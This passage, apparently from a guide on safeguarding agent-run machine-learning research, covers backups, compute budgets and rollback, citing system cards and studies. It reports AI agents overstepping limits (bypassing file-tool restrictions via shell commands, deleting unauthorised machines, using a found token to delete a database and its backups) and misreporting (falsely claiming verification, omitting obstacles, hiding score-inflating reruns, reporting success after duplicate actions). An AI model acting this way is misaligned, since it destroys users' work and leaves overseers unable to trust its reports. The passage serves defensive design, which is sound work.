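Some users had told the agent what not to do. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which an agent failed to follow instructions. In 38 it ignored them, and in 28 the software had dropped them while shortening a long conversation (some reports fell into both groups). A model that follows instructions more reliably would not solve the second problem, because the instruction is no longer in its context. Instructions also don't prevent mistakes in the commands an agent writes. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line interprets "~" as that directory.

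Technical barriers often covered only one route to a file. In 77 reports, the product restricted its own file tools, but the agent could perform the blocked action with an ordinary system command. Filters that search commands for dangerous words failed in 52 reports. Such a filter can block `rm`, the standard delete command, but miss a short Python program that deletes the same files.

A sandbox, which confines an agent to certain folders, limits how far damage spreads but doesn't protect the files in those folders. An agent usually needs to write to its project folder, which may hold the only copy of the images. People also turn off rules that are too strict. One user disabled delete protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Approval prompts prevented little damage because users had let the agent act without asking (80 reports)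 or the prompts did not make the effect of a command clear (31 reports).

Many programmers rely on the version-control program Git to undo mistakes, but it covers less than they may expect. Git tracks only the files that people add to it, and machine learning projects commonly exclude large files, which are usually the datasets and checkpoints. In the classifier project, the full version history would bring back a broken training script but not the images. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached files outside the project, which the project's Git history can't restore.

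Backups can't undo a leak. A project can cancel a leaked password and issue a new one, but it can't make leaked patient records private again. It should therefore keep patient records, like the test labels, where the agent cannot read them.

### How careful newer models are

A more careful model would lower the error rate, q. OpenAI has published measurements of this since December 2025, after it noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files while the model was working. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reversing them. It also built a test of whether models preserve a user's changes and avoid destructive actions.

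The table combines those results with later ones from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A perfect score is 1.

| Model | December 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 0.86 | – |
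| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.83 |

Scores rose considerably over the first few models and then slipped, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed its method. It tested and released earlier models with additional instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. OpenAI gives no task counts, so it is also hard to tell how much of the difference is chance. A gap of 0.05 could easily be luck if each model did 100 tasks, but almost certainly not if each did 1,000.

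Avoiding damage is easier for an agent than completing a task without causing any. When OpenAI counted only tasks that a model completed correctly without overwriting protected changes, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44. In a harder OpenAI test, the agent had to reverse its own changes after a long session and leave the simulated user's work alone. GPT-5.5 scored 0.52 for perfectly reversing its changes, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and 0.57 for preserving the user's work. Cleaning up after an experiment is a similar task, so a research project shouldn't leave it to an agent unless safe copies of the files exist elsewhere.

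In a case from OpenAI's own staff, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped their active programs and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might have been lost, and it stopped when the user objected. OpenAI does not say that the model deleted the machines themselves, but stopping the programs would have ended any experiment running on them.

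The same card describes damage to a research record. GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, knowing that it had not. The script contained the expected answer instead of computing it. No file was lost, and a backup would have preserved the false statement.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported roughly half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation and had both models generate a new one with simulated tools. An automated monitor then rated the behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%).

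If the flags are treated as independent events, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%. The flags also cover more than lost data. Deleting cloud data without approval counts as severity 3, but so does disabling a monitoring system or uploading confidential code, and none of OpenAI's four examples for Astra involves destroyed data. In 9.6% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. Excluding every task where either model did so gave a similar reduction of 57%.

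A separate test measured destructive actions directly, in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. Both scored 0.0% when they also received a policy on when to ask for confirmation, as they do by default for users. Again, no task count is reported. Even zero destructive actions in 300 tasks would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%, at which an agent that runs hundreds of cleanups could do serious damage.

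OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. Its opening summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This is a step backwards for experiment records, because if an agent's report omits that a third of the images failed to load, its accuracy figure is misleading even if every file is intact.

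### When the backups go too

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 depended on four conditions, and changing any one of them would have prevented or limited the loss.

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. It could have stopped there and asked for help.
2. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, and used it. A token stored out of its reach could not have done any harm.
3. The token allowed it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. A token with narrower rights, or a waiting period before deletion, would have left the data in place.
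4. The backups were on the same volume, so one command removed them as well.

The hosting company could restore the data only because the agent's token did not give access to the company's own disaster-recovery copies. The second step deserves particular attention with newer models, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was flagged more often than its predecessor for searching for credentials, although it received fewer flags overall.

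Research institutions have lost data in similar ways without any AI agent. In December 2021, a faulty backup program deleted about 34 million files, totaling about 77 terabytes, from the storage of Kyoto University's supercomputer. The files belonged to 14 research groups, four of which could not recover theirs from backups.

The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, replaced a script for deleting old log files while the script was still running. The system read the remaining instructions from the new version, where the variable that should have named the log folder had no value, so the cleanup command ran on the researchers' files instead. A backup program needs wide access, so a mistake in it can do more damage than a mistake in an experiment. The university afterwards planned to keep incremental backups, which preserve earlier versions of files, in addition to a mirror of the current ones.

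### Five protections, in order

The first protection is to make the raw data read-only before the agent starts. A different account should own the data and give the agent permission only to read it, because an agent running under the account that owns the files can remove a read-only mark. The agent then writes resized images and other processed data to a separate folder. This takes almost no effort and prevents the agent from overwriting the dataset, a mistake the earlier table lists as irreversible.

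Files that must change need versioned storage, which keeps the old contents when a program writes new ones under the same name. Checkpoints are the largest of these files. If the classifier has 25 million weights and its training state includes two more numbers per weight, a checkpoint takes 300 megabytes at four bytes per number. Saving one every 10 GPU-hours for the whole project produces 100 checkpoints, or 30 gigabytes, so the researchers can keep them all. For a language model with 70 billion weights, one such checkpoint would take 840 gigabytes, so the researchers would have to choose which to keep, giving priority to any they have tested or published.

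Experiment logs should be append-only. Each run gets its own file, and the program that launches the run, not the agent, records the command, the code version, the settings and the score. The agent can add its interpretation in a separate file. If the agent writes that it has verified a result, a reader can check the log to see whether the run took place.

Versioned storage doesn't help if the agent can delete the old versions too, so the third protection is a delay between a request to delete something and its actual removal. Suppose someone checks the pending deletions once a day and has a 40% chance of spotting a mistaken one. A one-day delay saves 40% of such files, three days save 78% and seven days save 97%. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the list. Pending files still take up space, so an agent that deletes files because the disk is full will see no immediate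 improvement and may delete more. The project therefore needs enough spare storage to hold pending files until the delay ends.

Fourth, at least one backup should be under credentials that the agent doesn't have and can't find. Extra copies under the same credentials add little protection. Suppose each disk has a 1% chance of failing during the project, and there is a 0.5% chance that the agent deletes everything it can reach. If disks fail independently, adding a third copy on another disk the agent can reach only reduces the chance of losing every copy from about 0.51% to 0.50%.

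| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|
| One copy | 1.5% |
| Two copies, both within the agent's reach | 0.51% |
| Three copies, all within the agent's reach | 0.50% |
| Two copies, one out of the agent's reach | 0.015% |

A third copy that the agent can reach protects against another disk failure but not against the agent, which by then accounts for nearly all the risk. A second copy that the agent can't reach cuts the risk to about one in 6,700. To keep that copy out of reach, the backup system should collect files from the agent's machine rather than have the agent send them, so that the agent never needs a password for the backup store. The backup must also keep older versions, because a mirror that always matches the current files will copy overwrites and deletions.

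The fifth protection is to test restoring data from the backup. A 10% chance that the protected backup is unusable, for example because it left out a folder or nobody has the decryption key, raises the risk of total loss from 0.015% to 0.16%. A test before the first full run can find such faults while the originals still exist.

For the test, the classifier project's team would restore everything to an empty folder on another machine and compare checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the contents do. The team would then load a restored checkpoint, confirm that it gets its recorded validation score, and continue training for a few steps. That takes a GPU-hour or two. The test also shows how long a restore takes, which matters if there is a deadline. At 100 megabytes per second, copying back the 77 terabytes that Kyoto lost would take about nine days. In a real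 recovery, the restored files should also go into a new folder, so that a bad backup can't overwrite whatever survived.

### How often to make copies

For raw data that never changes, one verified backup in a separate place is enough, plus a spare if the data is irreplaceable. For files that grow or change, the interval between copies limits how much work an accident can destroy. A project that makes a copy every T hours and restores the last one after an accident loses at most T hours of work, and T/2 on average if the damage happens at a random moment.

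This assumes that somebody notices at once. If the damage goes unnoticed for d hours, and people keep adding to the damaged file, going back to the last clean copy loses on average

T/2 + d

hours of work. Suppose people are correcting labels for the classifier project at a rate of 100 an hour, eight hours a day, five days a week, and everything goes into one file. The table shows how many corrections they lose on average.

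| Copies made | Damage noticed at once | After one working day | After one working week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2,000 | 2,800 | 6,000 |
| Daily | 400 | 1,200 | 4,400 |
| Hourly | 50 | 850 | 4,050 |

If the team notices the damage at once, switching from daily to hourly copies reduces the lost work by seven-eighths. If the team takes a week to notice, the switch reduces it by only 8%, and checking the file more often would help far more. A simple check is to confirm that the number of labels has not fallen. For raw data and finished results, which should not change, a program can recalculate the checksums before every full training run and compare them with a list that the agent cannot edit.

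The project also has to keep old copies long enough. With k copies at intervals of T hours, a clean one is certain to survive only if somebody notices the damage within

(k − 1)T

hours. Seven hourly copies guarantee only six hours, so damage that goes unnoticed for a full working day could spoil all of them. Seven daily copies guarantee six working days. To cover 20 working days with hourly copies alone, the project would need 161 of them. It could instead keep nine hourly copies, which cover the last working day, and 21 daily ones, which cover the last 20. Those 30 copies guarantee a clean version for the same period, and older damage costs at most a few more hours of work.

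The team can limit the loss further by starting a new label file each morning and making the previous day's file read-only, with a copy in the protected backup. An accident can then damage only the current day's corrections, at most 800 labels, even if nobody notices for a month.

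## How to spend a compute budget that cannot be refilled

Spent GPU-hours cannot be recovered, unlike a deleted file that has a backup. Ordinary work uses up the budget gradually, so no single step looks like the mistake. An agent can recover from a failed experiment by rerunning it, as long as the budget covers both the rerun and the run that the project has to deliver. Once the budget cannot cover both, another failure of the same kind is irreversible.

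### The point of no return

In the earlier sections, a full run of the image classifier took 100 GPU-hours, so a budget of 1,000 left plenty of room for mistakes. Suppose the agent now has to train a larger model, for which a full run takes 300. Each full run has a 30% chance of a hidden configuration error, such as a wrong setting that triggers no error message, and the agent discovers it only when the run is over. If every attempt carries the same independent risk, k runs produce at least one valid result with chance

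1 − 0.3ᵏ.

Three full runs give the agent a 97% chance of success. If it first spends 450 hours exploring ideas in smaller experiments, the remaining 550 hours cover only one full run, and the chance falls to 70%.

The point of no return is the last moment at which the project can still afford one complete final run. If B is again the compute budget and r is the reserve, meaning the cost of the final run and everything that has to follow it, the project reaches this point when it has used

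B − r

With a budget of B = 1,000 GPU-hours and runs that take r = 300 GPU-hours each, there is room for one more run until hour 700, two until hour 400, and three until hour 100.

| GPU-hours already used | Full runs left | Chance of a valid result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 3 | 97% |
| Over 100, up to 400 | 2 | 91% |
| Over 400, up to 700 | 1 | 70% |
| Over 700 | 0 | 0% |

The chance falls in steps. The single hour of exploration that takes the total past 400 lowers it by 21 percentage points, but exploring from hour 410 to hour 690 doesn't change it. The agent that explored for 450 hours could have done a second full run if it had stopped exploring 50 hours earlier.

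To track the point of no return, the program that launches jobs can subtract three amounts from B after every job: the hours used, the most that jobs still running could use, and the reserve. The remainder is available for exploration, and the program should not start an experiment that could use more than that.

The reserve has to cover more than training. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign in which agents refined language models. Of the 3,315 GPU-hours available, training used 54%, evaluation used 22%, and job startup used about 90 hours. The budget can also shrink during a campaign. In this one, the computing platform took back three of the four machines, at hours 46, 70 and 94. The deadline is a separate limit. A run that needs 300 GPU-hours takes about 38 hours on eight GPUs, so it must start at least that long before the deadline.

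An agent can't get around a compute limit by starting a training run that it has too little budget to finish. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which agents train models on a budget, even runs already in progress stop when the budget runs out. An agent that starts a 300-hour run with 290 hours left would be left with an unfinished model.

### Reserve the final run first

A team should reserve compute for the final run before it explores anything. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) describes a plan like this, written by an agent that had to train a model to turn business questions into database queries. The agent reserved 1,800 GPU-seconds for saving and cleanup and at least 3,000 for reloading the model and generating the final answers, and left only the rest for training. It capped its first pilot at 900 GPU-seconds. That cap was unworkable because the pilot also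 had to leave 1,800 for saving, so an amendment raised the cap to 2,700.

A project also needs a buffer for surprises. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) breaks down the compute behind SmolLM3, a language model with three billion weights. The main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, smaller test runs took 115,200, and a forced restart with its debugging took 46,080, about a tenth of the total. Hugging Face advises planning for all three. A tenth of the classifier project's budget would be 100 GPU-hours, or a third of a full run. A project with enough compute for only a few full runs can't count on a buffer to cover a repeat, so it has to catch most errors earlier.

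Agents don't reliably keep a reserve on their own, even when they can see their balance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 allowance for model calls in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses before it began to scale up a candidate, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. Two runs with Claude Opus 4.8 had the opposite problem and left over half of that allowance unspent. Those agents could check their balances at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to spend the money, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

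Agents also misjudge how much more budget they need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working on four kinds of task. For every step, they replayed the recording up to that point and asked the model how much more budget it would need, or whether success was now impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, underestimates were more common than overestimates. In runs that eventually failed, the models usually still considered the task feasible after 60% of the budget was gone, and called it impossible only in the last 20%. In the classifier project, a warning at hour 800 would come 100 hours after the point of no return.

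Most of those budgets were for tokens, so the models might estimate GPU-hours better or worse. But in a simulated warehouse, extrapolating from past spending often predicted total spending about as well as the models did. The launching program can do that calculation and protect the reserve without relying on the agent's judgment.

### Find errors in small runs

After using 450 GPU-hours, the agent has 550 left, enough for one 300-hour full run and 250 hours of pilots. Suppose a ten-hour pilot catches 80% of hidden configuration errors and never raises a false alarm. If 70 of every 100 configurations are sound, the pilot catches 24 of the 30 faulty ones and misses six, so 70 of the 76 that pass are sound. Running only a configuration that passes raises the final run's chance of a valid result from 70% to 92%.

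Whenever a pilot finds an error, the agent corrects it and tests the new configuration, which again has a 30% chance of a hidden error. On average this takes 1/0.76, or about 1.3 pilots, which cost 13 GPU-hours. In general, if e is the chance of a hidden error, c the fraction that a pilot catches and p the cost of one pilot, the final run succeeds with chance

(1 − e) / (1 − ec)

and the pilots cost on average

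p / (1 − ec).

Thirteen hours of pilots therefore raise the chance slightly more than a second full run, which would take 300 hours and raise it to 91%. This result depends on how much the pilots catch, since the chance is 82% with a catch rate of 50% and 98% with a catch rate of 95%. If the agent stops exploring at hour 350, it has enough hours left for two full runs with five pilots between them, and the chance is 99%.

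These formulas, like the earlier ones for retries, assume that attempts are independent, but an agent that misunderstands what a setting does may repeat the same error in every configuration.

A pilot can only reveal errors in the parts of the system it uses. It should therefore run the same code as the full run on the same number of processors, save a checkpoint, load it again and run the evaluation script on it. A shorter test that checks only whether training starts would use less compute, but it would not catch a faulty evaluation script before the 300 hours were gone.

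### What small runs miss

Some errors appear only in large or long runs, so repeating a pilot doesn't reveal them. If they make up a fifth of all hidden errors, the final run's chance of success can't exceed 92%, even if pilots catch every other error.

The SmolLM3 restart came from an error of this kind. After one trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, the model was performing worse than expected. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) attributes this to a bug in the training program, which split the model's calculations among several processors and gave them all the same random seed instead of different ones. The standard test model was small enough to train without splitting, so its runs never used the faulty code.

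Training can also become unstable at scale. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) examined number formats that save compute by storing values less precisely. Instabilities occurred mainly in larger models that trained for longer, and the affected runs did not recover. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports how often training had to restart from a checkpoint earlier than the latest one for each of six language models. For the largest, with 375 billion weights, this happened 13.8 times per 100,000 training steps in its first phase, compared with at most 1.2 times for four of the smaller models. The rate for a model with seven billion weights was 3.9, higher than for two models several times larger, so size doesn't fully explain the differences. The largest model also had different training data and processed more text per step.

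Researchers can provoke some of these problems in small models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two kinds of instability this way in 2023 and studied how they depend on the learning rate. A pilot with a deliberately high learning rate might therefore give some warning. But the cause of sudden jumps in training loss in large runs is still an open question, so a stable pilot doesn't show that the full run will be stable.

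Small runs can also favour the wrong choice without any bug. In Hugging Face's experience, researchers can confidently reject a change that does harm at small scale, but a change that helps needs a longer test. The K2-Horizon team found a possible exception when it compared three mixtures of training data. The mixture that did best in models with 1.5 billion weights was predicted to do worst at 32 billion, because mathematical data helps small models quickly while web text is more helpful to large ones. The predicted difference was only about two points, so a wrong choice would have reduced performance somewhat without ruining the project.

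### Decide in advance when to stop

A full run can serve as its own pilot if the agent checks it partway. After 13 hours of pilots, the agent has 537 GPU-hours left, so it can abandon a full run and still finish another only if it stops within the first 237 hours. If one check at hour 100 catches half of the errors the pilots missed, the chance of a valid result rises from 92% to about 96%.

The agent should write down its stopping rule before the run starts, and the rule should require more than one bad score. During the training of one K2-Horizon model, scores on two benchmarks dropped by about 28 and 15 percentage points at a single checkpoint, with no jump in the training loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint evaluated. Stopping at the first poor score would have wasted a sound run, so the agent should take a second measurement a few hours later.

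Retries need a limit as well. When the training loss of the largest K2-Horizon model jumped, a monitoring program restarted training from the latest checkpoint. It once restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times, and training recovered only after engineers went back another 500 steps. The team had set no limit so that repeated failures would draw an engineer's attention. An agent running overnight has nobody watching, so it could allow three attempts from one checkpoint, then try an older one, then stop.

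Exploration needs a stopping rule too, and even one that acts late can save many tokens. Lin and colleagues stopped runs as soon as the model predicted that success was impossible, which saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens that failed runs would have used. The success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The rule is worthwhile if the saved tokens allow another attempt before the point of no return, but not if the project would leave them unused.

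### Save checkpoints so that crashes cost hours

Without checkpoints, a crash destroys the whole run. If the agent starts a final run of 300 GPU-hours with 550 left in the budget, a crash in the last 50 would leave too few to start again. A crash at a random moment would therefore have a one-in-six chance of ending the project. With a checkpoint every ten GPU-hours, a crash loses at most ten GPU-hours of work.

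The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, but once had to roll its largest model back 4,217 steps, past about 16 more recent checkpoints. The agent therefore needs protected older checkpoints as well as the latest one. Checkpoints don't help with a configuration error present from the start, because every checkpoint contains it.

### How agents have spent fixed budgets

Agents did better than people on RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of time-limited AI research tasks, when the budget was small and worse when it was large, according to METR (2026). METR looked for the same crossover in newer models by having agents speed up the training of a small language model. It estimated the crossover at between zero and about $3,000, depending on the model. Beyond that, the money would have achieved more if spent on human work. Experiments made up roughly 70–90% of the cost of most runs,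 which METR attributes partly to an inefficient set-up. A project could use such an estimate to decide how much an agent should spend before a person takes over.

Many tests of this kind never force an agent into a decision it can't recover from. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a fixed number of dollars per task to cover both their own tokens and the programs they ran. Each agent started from existing code, tried changes until the money ran out, and then returned one of its solutions. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) gave agents 10 or 20 hours and didn't count the final evaluation toward that limit. High scores under these rules don't show that an agent would save 300 GPU-hours for one decisive run.

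The idea of always having something to return also applies to the classifier project. If the agent does a piloted full run at the start, it will probably have a valid classifier by about hour 313. It can then explore for another 370 hours and still have enough compute left for a second piloted run. If that run fails, it can deliver the first model.

The research group Epoch AI gave agents a harder problem and more compute. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of refining a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their techniques with a method from a recent paper that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after adjustment for its slower training and for improvements outside the rules. Claude Fable 5's technique did not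 improve performance.

When progress stalled, both agents reran nearly identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Claude Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. The best of several identical runs scores highest by luck, as does the best of several equally good models on a test set. Each rerun uses as much compute as testing a new idea, and reruns are useful only if the agent reports the average score and how much the scores vary.

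More compute might not have helped. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably learned about the human method during training but still did not fully solve the task. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out are bottlenecks, but their study covers only one research problem.

A fault outside an agent's own work can also waste compute. An O'Reilly article describes an agent that spent a night improving a small language model on a rented processor. Each experiment trained the model for five minutes, and the agent kept a change only if it beat the best result so far. Of the 40 experiments, the agent kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. The model's validation loss fell by 5.9%, but experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping.

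The cause was a linter, a program that checks and tidies code. Every time the agent saved its training script, the linter changed one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3. The agent never noticed because it compared its recorded versions of the script, not the file that ran. The article's author found the fault in the logs the next morning and estimated the loss at roughly four hours of compute. Forty runs of five minutes each take only three hours and 20 minutes, so the estimate must include time between runs.

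The cap limited each bad experiment to five minutes, but nothing limited how many the agent would run in a row. If a quarter of its ideas had still been working, the chance of nine straight failures would have been only about 8%. After five failures, the agent could have spent five minutes rerunning its best earlier configuration. A different score would have suggested that something other than its ideas had changed.

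The author's remedy is a three-line check before every experiment to confirm that the file is intact. For the classifier project's final run, the training program should also print the settings it has loaded, and the launching program should compare them with the written plan. If they differ, the launching program can stop the run in the first minute, leaving nearly all of the 300 GPU-hours unused.

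## How to use rollback and approval to make more errors recoverable

Comparing the loaded settings with the plan catches one kind of error, but others will get through. A project can deal with those through rollback and approval. Rollback returns the agent and its files to an earlier state after something has gone wrong. Approval requires the agent to ask a person before it takes a step that rollback can't reverse. In the earlier formulas, rollback lowers the irreversible share, u, and raises the repair rate, R, while approval prevents some irreversible errors.

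### How rollback works

A full rollback system works in five steps.

1. Before each of the agent's decisions, save a snapshot of the files, the running processes and the agent's context, all from the same moment.
2. Detect trouble. The agent may notice that it is stuck, or a separate reviewer may check its progress at intervals.
3. Choose a restore point. The best one is usually the latest snapshot from before the error, because it keeps the most sound work.
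4. Decide what the agent may remember, usually a short note on what it tried and why that failed.
5. Restore the snapshot, check that it matches the recorded state, and let the agent continue.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work. The system records the agent's context and every change to the project folder in a private store outside that folder. To go back, the agent picks from a list of up to 80 earlier points and writes a note to itself. The software then restores the files and rebuilds the earlier conversation from its log, without running the old commands again.

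AgentRewind does not restore running processes, although other systems do. A training program that the agent started after the restore point would keep running after a rollback and could overwrite the restored files. Before rolling back, a project that uses a system with this limitation should stop everything the agent has started since the restore point.

To test AgentRewind, Zhuang and colleagues created MettleBench, a set of 82 software engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. Some tasks contain irreversible steps. In one, the agent has to recover colleagues' deleted work from a code repository and erase leaked passwords from its history. If it erases the passwords first, it can permanently destroy the deleted work. After each submission, the agent learns only the first requirement it has failed, and the run ends if it fails the same one five times in a row.

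| What happens after a failed submission | Success, GPT-5.4 | Success, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agent continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Agent starts over with notes on its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Agent continues, but a monitor can block any action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Agent can rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Rewinding did best on average over three runs for both models, though its lead over restarting could be chance for GPT-5.4 mini. On a separate set of 89 command-line tasks, agents succeeded 83% of the time by rewinding, 79% by continuing and 71% by restarting.

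Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and resumed each one from a copy of its final state, with and without the ability to rewind. Agents rescued 30% of the runs when they could rewind and 8% when they couldn't. The agents had no limit on steps or tokens in any of these tests, so the results don't show how much rewinding helps when steps or tokens are limited.

### Why files and context must go back together

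When Zhuang and colleagues removed parts of AgentRewind, GPT-5.4 did much worse.

| What the rewind does | Success |
|---|---|
| Restores files and context, and keeps a note | 87.8% |
| Restores files only, and keeps a note | 65.9% |
| Restores files and context, without a note | 51.2% |
| Restores context only, and keeps a note | 43.9% |

Two of the three partial versions did worse than agents that never rewound, which succeeded 62.2% of the time. Rewinding only the context leaves the agent with a description of files it has since changed, and rewinding only the files leaves it with a record of work that no longer exists. Without a note, the agent is likely to repeat its mistake.

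One task shows why the choice of restore point matters. An agent had to repair a program library that reads astronomical images, catalogue a collection of images and leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It repaired the library but then ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six broken files with valid images. An agent that continued from there tried to recreate the broken files but couldn't match the originals. An agent that started over recovered the originals each time but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 restarts. An agent that could rewind returned to the moment before cataloguing, kept the repairs and finished the task.

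### When to go back and what to remember

An agent may not realise that it is stuck. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a reviewer to its method, Rollback-Induced Reflection. The reviewer, which is the same language model in another role, checks the run whenever the agent asks for a rollback, and otherwise every four to eight steps. If the reviewer decides to roll back, the model narrows down where the failure began, then picks the latest snapshot that avoids the cause. After the rollback, the agent keeps its goal, facts about its surroundings, a history of earlier attempts and an explanation of the latest failure. It discards claims about its current state, such as which objects it is holding, because the rollback may have made them false.

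They tested the method on household tasks and science experiments in text-based simulations, and on general questions that require searching the web and using files. They compared it with a plain agent, two methods in which the agent reflects on its mistakes, a tree search over possible actions, and an older rollback method.

| Average success | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
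| Plain agent, no recovery | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| Older rollback method | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
| Best of the five baselines | 43.9% | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

The new method's largest gain over the best baseline was 6.57 percentage points, with DeepSeek-V3. With the same model, the older rollback method did 15 points worse than no recovery, so rolling back at the wrong time or to the wrong place can lower performance. The older method rolled back about three times per science task, while the new one averaged fewer than 1.3 rollbacks, although it was allowed 20.

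Rollback does not help if the agent brings a wrong diagnosis back with it. In one household task, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It could hold only one object and picked up a hand towel first, so it could not pick up the cloth. The reviewer blamed the sink and the other objects. The first three rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was still holding the towel. The fourth went back far enough, but by then the agent's notes listed the cloth as something it could not pick up, so it took the towel again. In another failed run, the agent had a recipe for mixing paper with red paint. It read the recipe 13 times and tried 39 variations on how to refer to the paper, but never tried mixing.

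The failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined suggest that faulty plans and instructions often limit what rollback can achieve. If two consecutive rollbacks fail for the same reason, researchers could delete the agent's explanation of the failure from its notes, keep the raw observations, and ask a person or a fresh agent for a new diagnosis. The notes must also leave out any test-set scores.

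### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back the classifier project's folder does not recover used GPU-hours, retract an email or stop a job on another machine. It can also make the agent repeat an action, because the restored context has no record of it. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and found none that guarantees an outside action happens only once. In its example, an agent makes a bank transfer, crashes and resumes from an earlier snapshot. It then retries the transfer with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a second payment.

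Some methods restore an earlier state by resetting the environment and replaying the agent's actions. Yu and colleagues did this in simulations, where repeating actions is harmless, but in a real project it would launch the same training jobs again. A replay can also produce a different result, for example if a command depends on the network. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, therefore checks file hashes, database values and recorded outputs before it lets a restored agent act.

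The same problem occurs when an agent reruns code that failed halfway. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined recorded runs in which agents wrote code to use simulated apps, mostly a shop. When a block of code failed after some of its actions had taken effect, the agent's recovery did further harm in an estimated 25% of cases (95% interval 16% to 34%). Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an action. The others deleted users' data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. Across the whole sample, 49 of 51 harmful recoveries were uncorrected at the end of the run.

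Unique labels prevent duplicates only if a repeated request carries the same label as the original. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, the model gave the same operation a new label when it retried. Labeling each request by its content would have caught most duplicates, but it would also have treated repeats that the task required as duplicates. The same problem arises in research projects, where one training script may need to run five times with different random seeds. The program that launches jobs could instead take its labels from the written plan, such as "final run, seed 3", and reject any label that has already been used.

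Checking whether an action went through before repeating it prevents some duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which introduced the LIMBO benchmark, found that leading models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of episodes when a check could show that the first attempt had gone through. But a check can't distinguish a request that is still on its way from one that got lost. Li proves that an agent relying on checks can't rule out duplicates unless it knows the longest possible delay. If the computing cluster can take ten minutes to list a new job, the agent should wait at least that long before launching it again. The supervisor should also look at the job list, because agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action.

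### Compensating actions

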